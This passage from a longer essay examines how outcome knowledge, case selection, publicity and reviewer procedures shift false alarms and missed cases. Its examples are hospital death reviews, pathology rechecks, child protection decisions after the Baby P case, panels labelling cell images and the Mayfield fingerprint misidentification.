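Hospitals add to this bias when they choose which cases to examine. The Maastricht committee reviews only patients who died, on the assumption that their records contain more preventable harm. That may well be an efficient way to find failures, but it misses any failure that the patient survived. If 1,000 patients received the same dangerous treatment and 5% died, a review of deaths could examine at most 50 of the 1,000 failures. Reviewers who later came across one of the 950 survivors would be more inclined to excuse the treatment.

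The checking is uneven, as in the death penalty cases, but here the outcome influences both who gets reviewed and what the reviewers conclude. Banham-Hall and Stevens worry that hospitals may learn nothing from a serious mistake if the patient recovers. British law requires hospitals to be open with the family about errors when a patient dies, and Banham-Hall and Stevens also worry that hindsight bias may lead hospitals to tell families that an error caused the death when it did not.

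### How often reviewers agree

Klein and colleagues tested whether the Maastricht committee would reach the same verdict twice. They chose 50 records at random from 1,262 that the committee had already judged, and had it judge them again without access to its earlier decisions. To allow for agreement by luck, they used a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

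A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The committee found harm from care in 25 of the 50 records the first time and 28 the second, and gave the same answer both times for 41 (82%). Random guesses at those rates would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

Kappa was only 0.32 for whether the harm was preventable. Of the 23 harms in this comparison, the committee called 17 preventable the first time and 11 the second. Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist had studied the record both times and 0.03 when a different specialist had studied it the second time. These two figures come from very few cases, and the second could plausibly be as high as 0.55. Klein and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

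The committee knew both times that every patient had died, so its change of mind cannot be explained by a change in what it knew about the outcome. Better agreement would not remove hindsight bias either, because a committee that always knows about the death can be consistently too harsh.

Individual reviewers do even worse. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues studied 191 deaths of patients over 65 in England and Wales. Three or more doctors, trained for a day and a half, reviewed most of the deaths. Differences between the deaths accounted for only 27% of the variation in ratings. Another 14% came from some doctors being consistently harsher than others, and the remaining 58% came from doctors disagreeing about particular cases or from individual doctors being inconsistent. In signal detection terms, consistent harshness is a difference in threshold, while the rest of the noise makes it harder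 to tell preventable deaths from unavoidable ones. Telling every reviewer to apply the same threshold would therefore remove only a small part of the noise. Te (2022), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, examined whether reviewers' attitudes and backgrounds or patients' characteristics explained such disagreement, but much of it remained unexplained.

### The same deaths, counted in different ways

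In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical mistakes in hospitals killed up to 98,000 people a year in the United States. Two years later, the physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested how much such estimates depend on who reviews the deaths and what question they answer. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* describes their study, in which doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. The reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". In almost every case where one doctor blamed a death on an error, most of the other reviewers of that case disagreed. Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three months in good health with optimal care.

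Those percentages amount to roughly 25, seven and fewer than one of the 111 deaths. Part of the final drop comes from a statistical adjustment for disagreement between reviewers, and part from leaving out patients who would soon have died anyway. Whether to leave those patients out is a value judgement, because a hospital that shortens a dying patient's life by a month has still done serious harm.

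Lucian Leape, who helped write the Institute of Medicine report, objected that the sample was too small and accused Hayward of "statistical torturing". A commentary in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) suggested that the reviewers may have wanted low numbers, at least unconsciously, because the earlier estimates had made doctors look bad. It also noted that their 6% was close to the 8% in the Medical Practice Study, an earlier review by doctors who had no such motive. The raw figures were therefore similar, and much of the dispute was over how to interpret them.

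Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reanalysed the same American deaths together with the British ones. After they allowed for reviewers' inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths in either country were probably or definitely preventable. But a review that counts only deaths above a 50% cut-off can miss many deaths that each had a smaller chance of being prevented. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) gives the example of 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance of being prevented. Better care would have saved about 20 of those patients, but the review would count none of the deaths as avoidable. If the chance were 60%, the review would count all 100 as avoidable, although better care would have saved only about 60.

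Abel and Lyratzopoulos suggest averaging the reviewers' probabilities instead. The British reviewers' average was 17.5%, which would mean that better care could have saved more than one in six of the patients who died, if their estimates were accurate. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found little evidence that a reviewer's 20% corresponds to a true chance of 20%, and they recommend using the ratings only to rank cases by quality of care.

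### Why imperfect review inflates rare failures

Even unbiased reviewers will usually report too many failures when failures are rare. If p is the share of deaths that really were preventable, the share that reviewers report is:

observed share = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 deaths were preventable, and that reviewers recognise 90% of those and raise false alarms on 5% of the others. They would identify 90 of the 100 preventable deaths and wrongly blame care for 495 of the 9,900 unavoidable ones. They would therefore report 585 preventable deaths, or 5.9% of all deaths, nearly six times the true number. If hindsight bias then doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, they would report 10.8%, even though care had not changed.

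The overcount shrinks as failures become more common. At the same accuracy, reviewers would report failures in 22% of cases if the true share were 20%. If the true share were one in three, the false alarms and missed cases would cancel out, and above that reviewers would report too few failures.

In principle, an analyst who knows how accurate the reviewers are can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

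With the figures above, this correctly gives 1%. But if the analyst thinks the false alarm rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the answer more than doubles, to about 2.2%. Accurately estimating how often very rare failures happen therefore requires knowing the false alarm rate far more precisely than anyone does in a typical hospital review.

Pooling several doctors' opinions reduces the inflation, but much of it may remain. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007, *Overestimating Outcome Rates*) simulated reviews with the levels of agreement found in earlier studies. They concluded that a majority vote of three reviewers could overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as the combined view of 50 reviewers. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true share is below about 20% and reviewers agree only moderately.

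The direction of the error still depends on how cautious the reviewers are. Kobewka and colleagues had four doctors rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa, then used a statistical model to infer two underlying groups from the pattern of ratings. They estimated that 8.4% of the deaths were in the "possibly preventable" group. A single doctor gave a rating above 50 out of 100 to 25% of those deaths and 0.6% of the others. By the formula, such doctors should report about 2.6% of all deaths as preventable, and 2.6% of the actual ratings were above 50. If all the possibly preventable deaths were in fact preventable, these reviewers reported far too few. But Kobewka and colleagues think only a fraction of them were, and the estimates of the reviewers' accuracy are so uncertain that the reviewers could have reported either too many or too few.

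Applying a small review's results to a whole country can greatly magnify its errors. According to AHCJ's *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics*, an article for health journalists, a 2016 analysis extrapolated from unrepresentative patients to conclude that hospital mistakes kill more than 250,000 Americans a year. In 2020, Yale researchers combined several studies and estimated about 22,000 deaths a year, mostly among people with less than three months to live.

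### Random and targeted review in pathology

The choice of cases can change an error rate as much as the reviewers do. Pathologists examine tissue samples, for example to diagnose cancer, and a colleague can recheck the same sample later. *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a comparison that the pathologist Stephen Raab and colleagues published in 2008. For five years, pathologists at one institution rechecked randomly chosen cases. They then spent a year rechecking consecutive cases from five specialties in which diagnosis is difficult.

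| | Random review | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rechecked | about 7,500 | 380 |
| Errors found | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors found | 27 (0.4%) | 12 (3.2%) |

The pathologists found about five times as many errors per case in the targeted review as in the random review, and about nine times as many major errors. Targeting was clearly the better use of their time for finding mistakes, but the targeted rate would have greatly overstated how often the institution made them. The random sample was 3.5% of all cases, which implies a total of about 214,000. Applying the random rate to that total gives about 5,600 errors, while the targeted rate gives about 28,000.

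Even the targeted rate was an average across five specialties with very different error rates. The pathologists found no major errors in two specialties, but found them in 6% of cases in the worst one. An institution could therefore raise or lower its reported rate by choosing which cases to recheck.

The researchers picked those specialties for their difficulty, which probably explains much of the difference. It is less clear how many of the "errors" were mistakes, because in fields where pathologists often disagree, a second opinion can differ from the first without being better. The pathologists may also have looked harder when they expected to find problems. Researchers could separate these explanations by mixing targeted and random samples, not telling the pathologists which were which, and checking the disputed diagnoses against what later happened to the patients.

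### Reviews as a source of lessons

Many doctors who run these reviews would say the purpose is to improve care, and that the exact number of preventable deaths hardly matters. Despite finding poor agreement, Klein and colleagues defend their committee on these grounds, arguing that any preventable cause is worth removing and that feedback to staff is "mandatory". Abel and Lyratzopoulos think that reviewing deaths may encourage hospital leaders to reflect on their own performance, but they strongly oppose using the results to rank hospitals. The British government planned to review 2,000 deaths a year across about 160 English hospitals. If 5% were preventable, each hospital would average less than one preventable death a year, so the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

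A false alarm may do little damage when the purpose of a review is learning. If a committee wrongly concludes that a faster scan would have saved a patient, the hospital might still benefit from faster scans. Reviewers may also agree more about what went wrong than about whether it could have been avoided. The Maastricht committee judged nine harms preventable both times it reviewed them, and it named the same cause both times in 78% of those cases, although nine cases are too few to rely on.

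However, hindsight bias affects which lessons reviewers find. A committee that sees only deaths will recommend precautions against whatever those patients died of, even if doctors had good reason to think it unlikely. It won't see the mistakes that patients survived, or the harm that extra precautions do to other patients. Staff may also reject the lesson if they think the verdict is unfair. Klein and colleagues report that doctors commonly respond to a finding of preventable harm by disputing it instead of improving care. And a lesson is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Te studied a British hospital organisation where case reviews were well established, but little of the information passed from the wards to the board.

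Kobewka and colleagues would stop counting preventable deaths and instead track problems that are easier to recognise, such as infections caught in hospital and mistakes in giving medicines, regardless of how much harm each one causes. This would largely avoid hindsight bias, since staff can record a wrong dose without knowing whether the patient lived. It would help less with complicated failures of judgement, such as an overlooked diagnosis, which are harder to define in advance.

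### A blinded comparison with real records

The experiments show that knowing the outcome influences doctors' verdicts, but they used short written cases, and nobody's reputation depended on the answers. Real records contain far more detail, which could weaken the bias or give reviewers more to criticise. To measure the bias in practice, researchers could take the full records of patients who died and of similar patients who survived, and cut each record off just before the outcome became clear. They would then randomly assign reviewers to see either the shortened record alone or the same record with the outcome added.

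They would also need a way to identify real failures without relying on the reviewers. One option is to include records of care that clearly broke rules doctors had agreed beforehand, such as giving a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it, alongside records of care that a large panel had judged sound without knowing the outcome. They could then measure how much more often reviewers criticise sound care when they know the patient died, and how much more often reviewers excuse a real failure when they know the patient lived.

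PSNet, an American patient safety website, advises hospitals to hide the outcome from anyone classifying diagnostic mistakes. This is harder in a death review, because reviewers have to know that the patient died to judge whether the death was preventable. They could work in two stages, first recording a verdict on the care, then learning the outcome and judging whether the care caused it. They might still guess the outcome from the notes, for example from a sudden transfer to intensive care. Asking them to write down their guess before the second stage would show how often the blinding had failed.

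## Do experts raise more false alarms after a publicised failure?

A publicised failure can change the decisions that experts make next. Tetlock and Mellers would expect a publicised miss to lower experts' thresholds for raising an alarm, leading to more alarms, both true and false. A well-documented example is the reaction in English child protection to the death of Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called "Baby P". Here, a missed case is a seriously abused or neglected child whom social workers leave at risk, and a false alarm is a family they treat as dangerous when it is not.

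### Care applications after Baby P

Peter died in north London in August 2007, aged 17 months, with more than 50 injuries. Social workers and health staff had seen him 60 times, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell. The national media first reported the case on 11 November 2008, when court proceedings revealed how he had died. Much of the coverage attacked social workers as a profession.

An English council can ask a court for a care order if it believes a parent's care is causing or is likely to cause a child significant harm. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* gives monthly totals of these applications from Cafcass, the body that represents children's interests in the family courts.

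| Month | Care applications in England |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | 367 |
| November 2008 | 592 |
| December 2008 | 716 |
| March 2009 | 739 |

The March figure was 38% higher than in March 2008. It was also twice the June figure, but June was unusually low. Irwin Mitchell reports 6,488 applications in the year from April 2008 and 8,694 in the following year, an increase of 34%.

New court rules probably explain why applications for care orders were low in the summer of 2008. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders*, found that applications fell by 26% between the first and second quarters of that year. In April, courts began to require more preparation from councils, and councils became responsible for court fees of up to £4,825 a case. London boroughs, which had tried out the rules a year earlier, saw no fall. Elsewhere, applications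 were already recovering before the publicity, so part of the later surge may have been councils catching up on cases they had delayed.

Applications levelled off in late 2009 at a higher level than in any earlier quarter since April 2007. They reached a record 972 in May 2012, according to Full Fact's *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications* (2012). Catching up on earlier cases should have produced only a temporary rise. The increase also fits the timing of the publicity better than that of the death, since applications did not rise immediately after Peter died.

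### What councils said about their own thresholds

Macleod and colleagues carried out their study for the Local Government Association, which represents councils. They surveyed directors of children's services and interviewed staff at six councils. Of the 37 directors who replied, 25 reported more care applications since the publicity. On the types of case, 25 reported no change and ten reported a change, most often more neglect.

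Hardly any interviewees said they had become more cautious. They mentioned "defensive practice", meaning decisions that protect staff from blame, but always said it happened in other teams, councils or agencies. One head of a legal team said that their own council accepted as much risk as before, while other councils had lowered their threshold. These accounts cannot all be right. Some interviewees warned that the public criticism had made it very hard for social workers to reflect openly on their practice.

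Other answers suggest that thresholds did change. Two directors said their staff were likely to apply for an order sooner than before. A new report of concern, called a referral, usually takes a long time to lead to a court application, so Macleod and colleagues think that many of the first extra applications involved families whom social workers already knew. Social workers had been trying to help these families without going to court, and there is little sign that the families had suddenly become more dangerous.

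People outside the councils also became quicker to raise concerns. Referrals to one team rose from about 130 a month to 160 in November and December 2008, then fell back. In another council, more than half the referrals made just after the publicity did not justify even an initial assessment.

In the survey, 25 directors saw no change in the share of applications that courts approved, and three thought it had risen. This is the survey's best evidence against a large rise in false alarms, because courts should have rejected a larger share if councils had brought many weak cases. But the directors answered between August and November 2009, no more than about a year after the publicity. Irwin Mitchell gives average waits of 45 to 57 weeks for an order, depending on the court, so many of the extra cases had probably not finished. Judges had also seen the news about Peter and may have changed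 their own thresholds for approving applications.

### Fear or better detection

Anthony Douglas, the chief executive of Cafcass, told reporters there was no evidence that councils were taking children into care needlessly. He thought councils were now protecting more children who would otherwise have been at risk of neglect or harm. Cafcass later surveyed guardians, who represent children in care cases, about the reasons for the increase. They still mentioned Baby P in 2012, but they more often pointed to changes in how councils worked. According to Full Fact, they said council lawyers were acting faster, and social workers were assessing risk more thoroughly and better understood how neglect damages children.

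The social work lecturer Rick Hood gives more weight to fear. He argues that public scandals reduce confidence in child protection services and encourage a "take no risks" attitude, which brings more families into the system. He accepts that rising abuse during an economic crisis, or greater vigilance, could also have increased the workload.

If councils had previously demanded too much evidence before going to court, frightened social workers could have improved detection by moving the threshold closer to the best level. The practical disagreement is over how many of the extra cases were real. Douglas's lack of evidence for needless removals does little to settle this, because a child taken from a safe home can look just like a child whom removal saved.

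### What falling yield shows

If social workers lowered their threshold, the share of referrals in which they detected abuse should have fallen. The law lecturers Lauren Devine and Stephen Parker examined official English figures. Devine writes in *The current child protection system puts too much pressure on social workers* that the share fell from 24% in 1991–92 to 7.4% in 2013–14. Referrals rose by 311% over the same 22 years, according to a university press release reproduced in Pink Tape's *Rethinking Child Protection Strategy* (2015).

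These figures allow a rough estimate of what the extra referrals achieved. For every 1,000 referrals at the start, there were 4,110 by the end. Social workers detected abuse in 240 of the original 1,000 and in about 304 of the later 4,110. The additional 3,110 referrals therefore produced about 64 more detections, a yield of 2%. If both figures count referrals in the same way, detections rose by about a quarter, although Community Care's *No increase in child abuse detection since Children Act* reports no increase.

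The publicity about Peter came 17 years into this period, so it cannot explain the whole decline. Devine also points out that referrals include both requests for help and suspicions of abuse. When more struggling parents ask for support, yield falls even if social workers judge suspected abuse as before.

Figures for formal investigations are more useful, because a council opens one only when it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm. Bilson, Featherstone and Martin report in *How child protection's investigative turn impacts on poor and deprived communities* that referrals in England rose by 6% between 2009–10 and 2015–16, while investigations rose by 93%. Investigations that did not lead to a child protection plan, the formal programme for keeping a child safe, rose by 143%. Since these grew faster than all investigations, the share that led to a plan must have fallen. If half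 of investigations led to a plan at the start, about 37% would have done so at the end, although the number of these plans would have risen by more than 40%.

Most of this change happened inside the councils. In 2009–10 they investigated one referral in seven, and by 2015–16 more than one in four, according to *Inequalities in English child protection practice under austerity*. Councils seem to have lowered their threshold for investigating. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Baby P case, because Hood found that councils' use of child protection measures had risen almost every year since 2001, though faster after 2009.

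Bilson and colleagues also report that findings of physical and sexual abuse stayed fairly level, while plans for neglect and emotional abuse increased. This would fit the Cafcass view if social workers had finally begun to take neglect seriously. But neglect has no sharp boundary, and in experiments by Levari and colleagues, people widened such categories without noticing. A protection plan is another official judgement, so a rise in plans cannot prove that more children were in danger.

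Even a clear fall in yield does not show how the number of missed cases changed. Suppose social workers assess 10,000 children, of whom 500 are seriously abused. The table compares two changes that produce the same fall in yield.

| | Before | Lower threshold | Weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused children found (of 500) | 300 | 383 | 300 |
| Abused children missed | 200 | 117 | 200 |
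| False alarms (of 9,500) | 475 | 1,140 | 900 |
| Yield | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In the middle column, social workers find 83 more abused children but also raise 665 more false alarms. In the last column, they raise 425 more false alarms and find no additional abused children. Someone who saw only the yield could not tell the two cases apart.

The outcome in the last column is realistic, because a surge of cases can make assessments worse. Staff told Macleod and colleagues that they were working "flat out" and struggling to make progress on cases. Managers had less time to supervise them, and experienced social workers were leaving. A council in this position might investigate far more families and still miss a child like Peter.

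Yield also leaves out abused children whom nobody refers. In the University of Edinburgh's *Making the case for Rethinking Child Protection Strategy*, Devine and Parker acknowledge that the decline could mean either that many abused children are never referred or that social workers assess referred children wrongly. Devine adds a third possibility, that abuse is less common than estimated.

### Doctors after a patient comes to harm

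National totals combine the decisions of thousands of people and change for many reasons. Researchers can use medical records to follow the same expert before and after a single bad outcome, without relying on the expert's own account.

*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied doctors in Ontario, Canada. Warfarin reduces the risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers identified doctors whose patient had a major bleed while taking warfarin, and doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking it. For each doctor, they compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation, one treated before the event and one after, and adjusted for each patient's risk of stroke and bleeding.

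Choudhry and colleagues found that after a patient had a bleed, the odds that the doctor prescribed warfarin to the next patient were 21% lower (confidence interval: 38% lower to no change). After a stroke, prescribing did not change significantly. Doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, about as often after a bleed as before, so the bleed did not make them wary of medicines in general. The effect on warfarin prescribing did not seem to fade, as the reductions were larger when more time had passed between the bleed and the later patient's treatment.

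These doctors reacted when a patient was harmed after treatment, but showed no detectable reaction when a patient was harmed after going untreated. English social workers, however, seem to have reacted strongly to a failure to act. Blame may be one reason for the difference. A doctor whose untreated patient has a stroke may never think of it as a mistake, whereas newspapers told social workers for months that they should have removed Peter from his home.

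Doctors can also shift in either direction, depending on which choice went wrong. The health economist Manasvini Singh (2021) analysed 86,345 births handled by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. According to her university, UMass Amherst, doctors were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to perform a caesarean on their next patient after complications in a vaginal delivery. After complications in a caesarean, they were 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. The ranges reflect different statistical models, and the largest estimates amount to relative increases of about 3.5%.

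Singh explains this as a change in the doctor's threshold for an emergency caesarean. The order of patients is random, so one patient's complications are no medical reason to treat the next differently. She found no evidence in earlier research that switching methods prevents further complications.

The shifts in the delivery room were much smaller than the 34% increase in care applications. The comparison is loose because the decisions are different, but it suggests that the memory of one bad case would not be enough to cause a national surge. Publicity reaches every expert at once, along with their managers and the people who refer cases to them.

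### Removals after publicised deaths in the United States

In *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, Heath (2023) tested whether publicity changes decisions. She searched the archives of 108 American local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and found 60 occasions when coverage of children's deaths from abuse or neglect was exceptionally heavy. She then compared child protection in the affected states and counties with that in places with no such coverage then or in the previous three years.

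In the two years after a highly publicised death, the rate at which agencies removed children under ten from home for the first time rose by 19%. An increase that large occurred in only 3.9% of ordinary years. Deaths with heavy coverage but no story in the first five pages of a newspaper had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. On average, three children die from abuse or neglect each month in each state, so an agency can learn little from one more death about the danger to other children. Heath concludes that agencies respond mainly to scrutiny.

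None of the 60 most heavily reported deaths coincided with a local team's appearance in a national sports final, a local mass shooting or a weather emergency. Coverage therefore depended partly on what else was in the news, which makes it less likely that agencies were simply reacting to deaths that revealed worse official failures.

Members of the public made only 2% more reports, an increase that could have been due to chance, but the share of investigated cases that ended in removal rose by 10%. Like the English councils, the agencies changed how they acted on the reports they received.

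Heath also used earlier records to predict how likely each investigated child was to be the subject of another accepted report within six months if left at home. Removals rose by 30% among the tenth of children at highest predicted risk and did not detectably change among the four-tenths at lowest risk. This is roughly the pattern to expect if investigators can judge risk and have lowered their threshold for removal. Only about 5% of investigated reports normally lead to removal, so even a noticeably lower threshold would mostly affect children at high risk.

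The extra removals still included more doubtful cases. Courts permanently ended parents' rights for 8% more children, but the share of removed children affected fell by 8%. As in the English figures, agencies found more serious cases, but these made up a smaller share of the total. Judges could also have changed their standards.

Removals also rose more for Black children than for White children at the same predicted risk. In the middle of the risk scale, the increase was about ten times as large for Black children. Heath cannot tell whether either group's removal rate was too high or too low, but the difference between children at the same predicted risk suggests that something besides the evidence affected the decisions.

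### Whether the extra removals helped children

Heath's hospital data provide some of the best evidence that agencies had been missing real cases. After a publicised death, hospital stays involving an injury fell by 9.5% among children on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and stays for conditions closely linked to abuse or neglect fell by 10%. Hospital stays did not change detectably among privately insured children, whom agencies investigate less often. For about every six extra removals, there was one fewer hospital stay for injury.

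These results come from only 15 states and counties. A publicised death may also bring agencies more money and make parents more careful, so the fall in injuries measures the benefit of the whole reaction, not of removals alone. It also leaves out the harm that removal does to children who would have been safe at home.

Heath cites an earlier study by Warburton and colleagues with less favourable results. After a highly publicised death in Ontario, agencies removed more older children, who were then less likely to finish high school and more likely to receive welfare payments. Heath also cites American research in which removal helped younger children in borderline cases but harmed older ones. A lower threshold for removal could therefore be appropriate for babies but not for teenagers.

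Deaths are too rare to settle much about whether removing more children protects them. Heath found no detectable change in deaths from accidents and homicide after agencies removed more children. A study in JAMA Network Open compared 24,108 deaths from abuse or neglect with American foster care records from 2010 to 2023, and found that deaths did not appear to fall when more children entered care or rise when fewer did. NCCPR, which campaigns against unnecessary removals, treats this as proof that removing more children does not prevent deaths in *The “logic” behind America’s massive child welfare surveillance state is the equivalent* (2026). That conclusion is too strong, because if removals rise in places where children are in more danger, the danger could hide any lives saved. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a large increase in removals would obviously save many lives.

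### Data that would settle the question in England

To find out whether the extra alarms in England were warranted, researchers would need to compare similar children whom social workers did and did not remove. As Chan and colleagues did with radiologists, they could study places where cases go to whoever is on duty, so that borderline children enter care or stay at home by chance. They could then follow the children for years through hospital, school and police records, and compare cases from before and after November 2008. If borderline children who entered care in 2009 did better than those who stayed at home, the extra alarms were worthwhile, but if they did worse, the threshold for removal had fallen too far.

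Missed cases would need a separate measure that includes children nobody had referred. Hospital admissions for injuries typical of abuse would include many of them. If admissions fell most in the councils where applications rose most, missed cases probably declined. If admissions stayed the same while investigations multiplied, overloaded social workers may have become worse at recognising danger.

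Researchers could prepare to study the next reaction to a publicised failure as it happens, rather than reconstruct it afterwards. A national review of the death of baby Victoria Marten has again led to calls for earlier action, which the government accepted in the Department for Education's *Protecting all vulnerable babies better*, published in July 2026. On 31 March 2025, 3,930 babies under one and 1,430 unborn babies in England had child protection plans, according to the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *National review calls for urgent action to protect vulnerable unborn babies*. If those numbers now rise, councils could record the strength of the evidence in each new case and later check what happened to each child, including those for whom they decided against a plan.

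## Do extra reviewers and better procedures reduce both errors?

Institutions often respond to a publicised failure by adding another round of review. Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 cases, 100 of which are real failures, and flags 90% of the real failures (90 cases) and 5% of the harmless cases (495). A second reviewer, who is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, then rechecks only the flagged cases and confirms 81 of the real failures and about 25 of the harmless ones. False alarms fall by 95%, but missed cases rise from 10 to 19, because the second reviewer wrongly clears nine real failures and never sees the ten that the first reviewer missed.

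This second reading prevents about 470 false alarms but adds nine misses, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm. A third reviewer who rechecked the remaining flags would remove only about 24 more false alarms and add eight misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares the two-stage review with other ways of using extra reviewers who are equally good.

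| Procedure | Cases read | Real failures missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10,000 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| A second reviewer rechecks flagged cases | 10,585 | 19 | 25 | 77% |
| A second reviewer rechecks cleared cases | 19,415 | 1 | 965 | 9% |
| Two reviewers read everything and a third settles disagreements | 20,959 | 3 | 72 | 58% |

Only the last procedure reduces both errors, and it takes about twice as much reading as the two-stage review. Because real failures are scarce among cleared cases, the second reviewer has to read 9,415 of these cases to find nine more failures, and also raises 470 false alarms.

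All of this assumes that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that the second reviewer accepts the first reviewer's verdict on half of the flagged cases without really checking, and judges the rest independently. About 260 false alarms then remain instead of 25, while misses rise to 14 or 15 instead of 19. A deferential second reviewer therefore adds few misses but removes far fewer false alarms than an independent one.

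### When a majority vote makes misses more common

Reviewers can also make the same errors without copying one another. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which university students classified photographs of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous, but did not learn whether their answers were right. To imitate panels of different sizes, the researchers randomly drew one, three, five or seven students' answers for each photograph and took the majority verdict.

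In most batches, larger panels made fewer errors of both kinds. But when 10% of cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the miss rate rose with panel size. When 90% were cancerous, the false alarm rate rose with panel size.

A short calculation explains why. Let p be the chance that each person recognises a cancerous cell, and suppose three people vote independently. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the person who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability:

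p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is less than p when (1 − p)(1 − 2p) is positive, which is when p is below one half. If each person recognises 70% of cancerous cells, a panel of three would recognise 78%. If each recognises 48.9%, as the students did, a panel of three would recognise 48.4% and a panel of seven 47.6%.

The formula already assumes independent votes, so independence alone cannot make a majority vote accurate. The prevalence effect had made the typical student too reluctant to call a cell cancerous, and the majority vote strengthened that shared tendency. Requiring fewer votes could produce much better results from the same answers. Suppose each student also raises false alarms on 5% of healthy cells, a figure chosen for illustration. If two votes out of seven were enough to call a cell cancerous, the panel would detect 93% of cancerous cells and raise false alarms on 4.4% of healthy ones.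 Real panels would gain less, because nearly everyone misjudges certain cells.

### Balanced feedback and group recalibration

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. They divided the app's users at random among four versions of a contest, and 290 people took part. In every version, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images were tests with known answers, which users learned after responding. The versions differed in whether 20% or 50% of these test images showed cancerous cells, and in whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

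When the test images matched the 20% base rate, users missed about 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of healthy ones. With balanced feedback, in which half the test images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. They labeled the same cells in both conditions, so an institution can apparently lower reviewers' threshold for flagging a case without changing the real cases they review.

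Asking for probabilities helped when the researchers pooled nine users' answers for each image. With 20% feedback, groups that answered yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed far fewer, because an unsure user's answer of 45% raises the average more than a "no" would.

The researchers also recalibrated the ratings, which means correcting them for a consistent tendency to be too high or too low. They used the test images to estimate two numbers, α and β, and then replaced each probability p with a corrected probability f:

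ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

A positive β raises every rating, while α makes ratings more or less extreme. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.2, a rating of 30% becomes 59%, so the cell counts as cancerous.

Correcting each person separately made detection worse. With 20% feedback, individuals' misses rose to about 60%, while their false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few test images for a stable correction. Another, deeper reason may be that someone who discriminates poorly should rely heavily on the base rate, so an honest rating will usually fall on the "healthy" side, even when the cell looks suspicious.

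Averaging these cautious ratings produced group ratings that were much too low. For example, about 75% of the cells that a group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. When the researchers also recalibrated the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The formula for d′ gives about 3.2 for these corrected groups, compared with about 1.5 for individuals before any correction. This improvement in discrimination must have come from combining nine people's ratings. The final correction cannot improve discrimination by itself because, as long as α is positive, it leaves the cells in the same order of suspicion and so works like a lower threshold.

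This is the strongest experimental evidence here that a procedure can reduce both errors, but its 20% base rate is far higher than that of most serious failures. At a 1% base rate, the same error rates would mean nine missed cases and 297 false alarms per 10,000 cases, and only 23% of flagged cases would be real. The error rates might also change, because people would see fewer real cases.

An institution also needs to measure its own reviewers' bias before correcting it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Their judgements were especially prone to false positives, whereas the groups on DiagnosUs had rated cancer too low. A correction that suited one set of people would worsen the other's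 errors. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, although Friedman tested them with survey questions, not real casework.

### Four experts and one wrong fingerprint

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner verified the match, and their unit chief and a court-appointed expert agreed. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) recounts that the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

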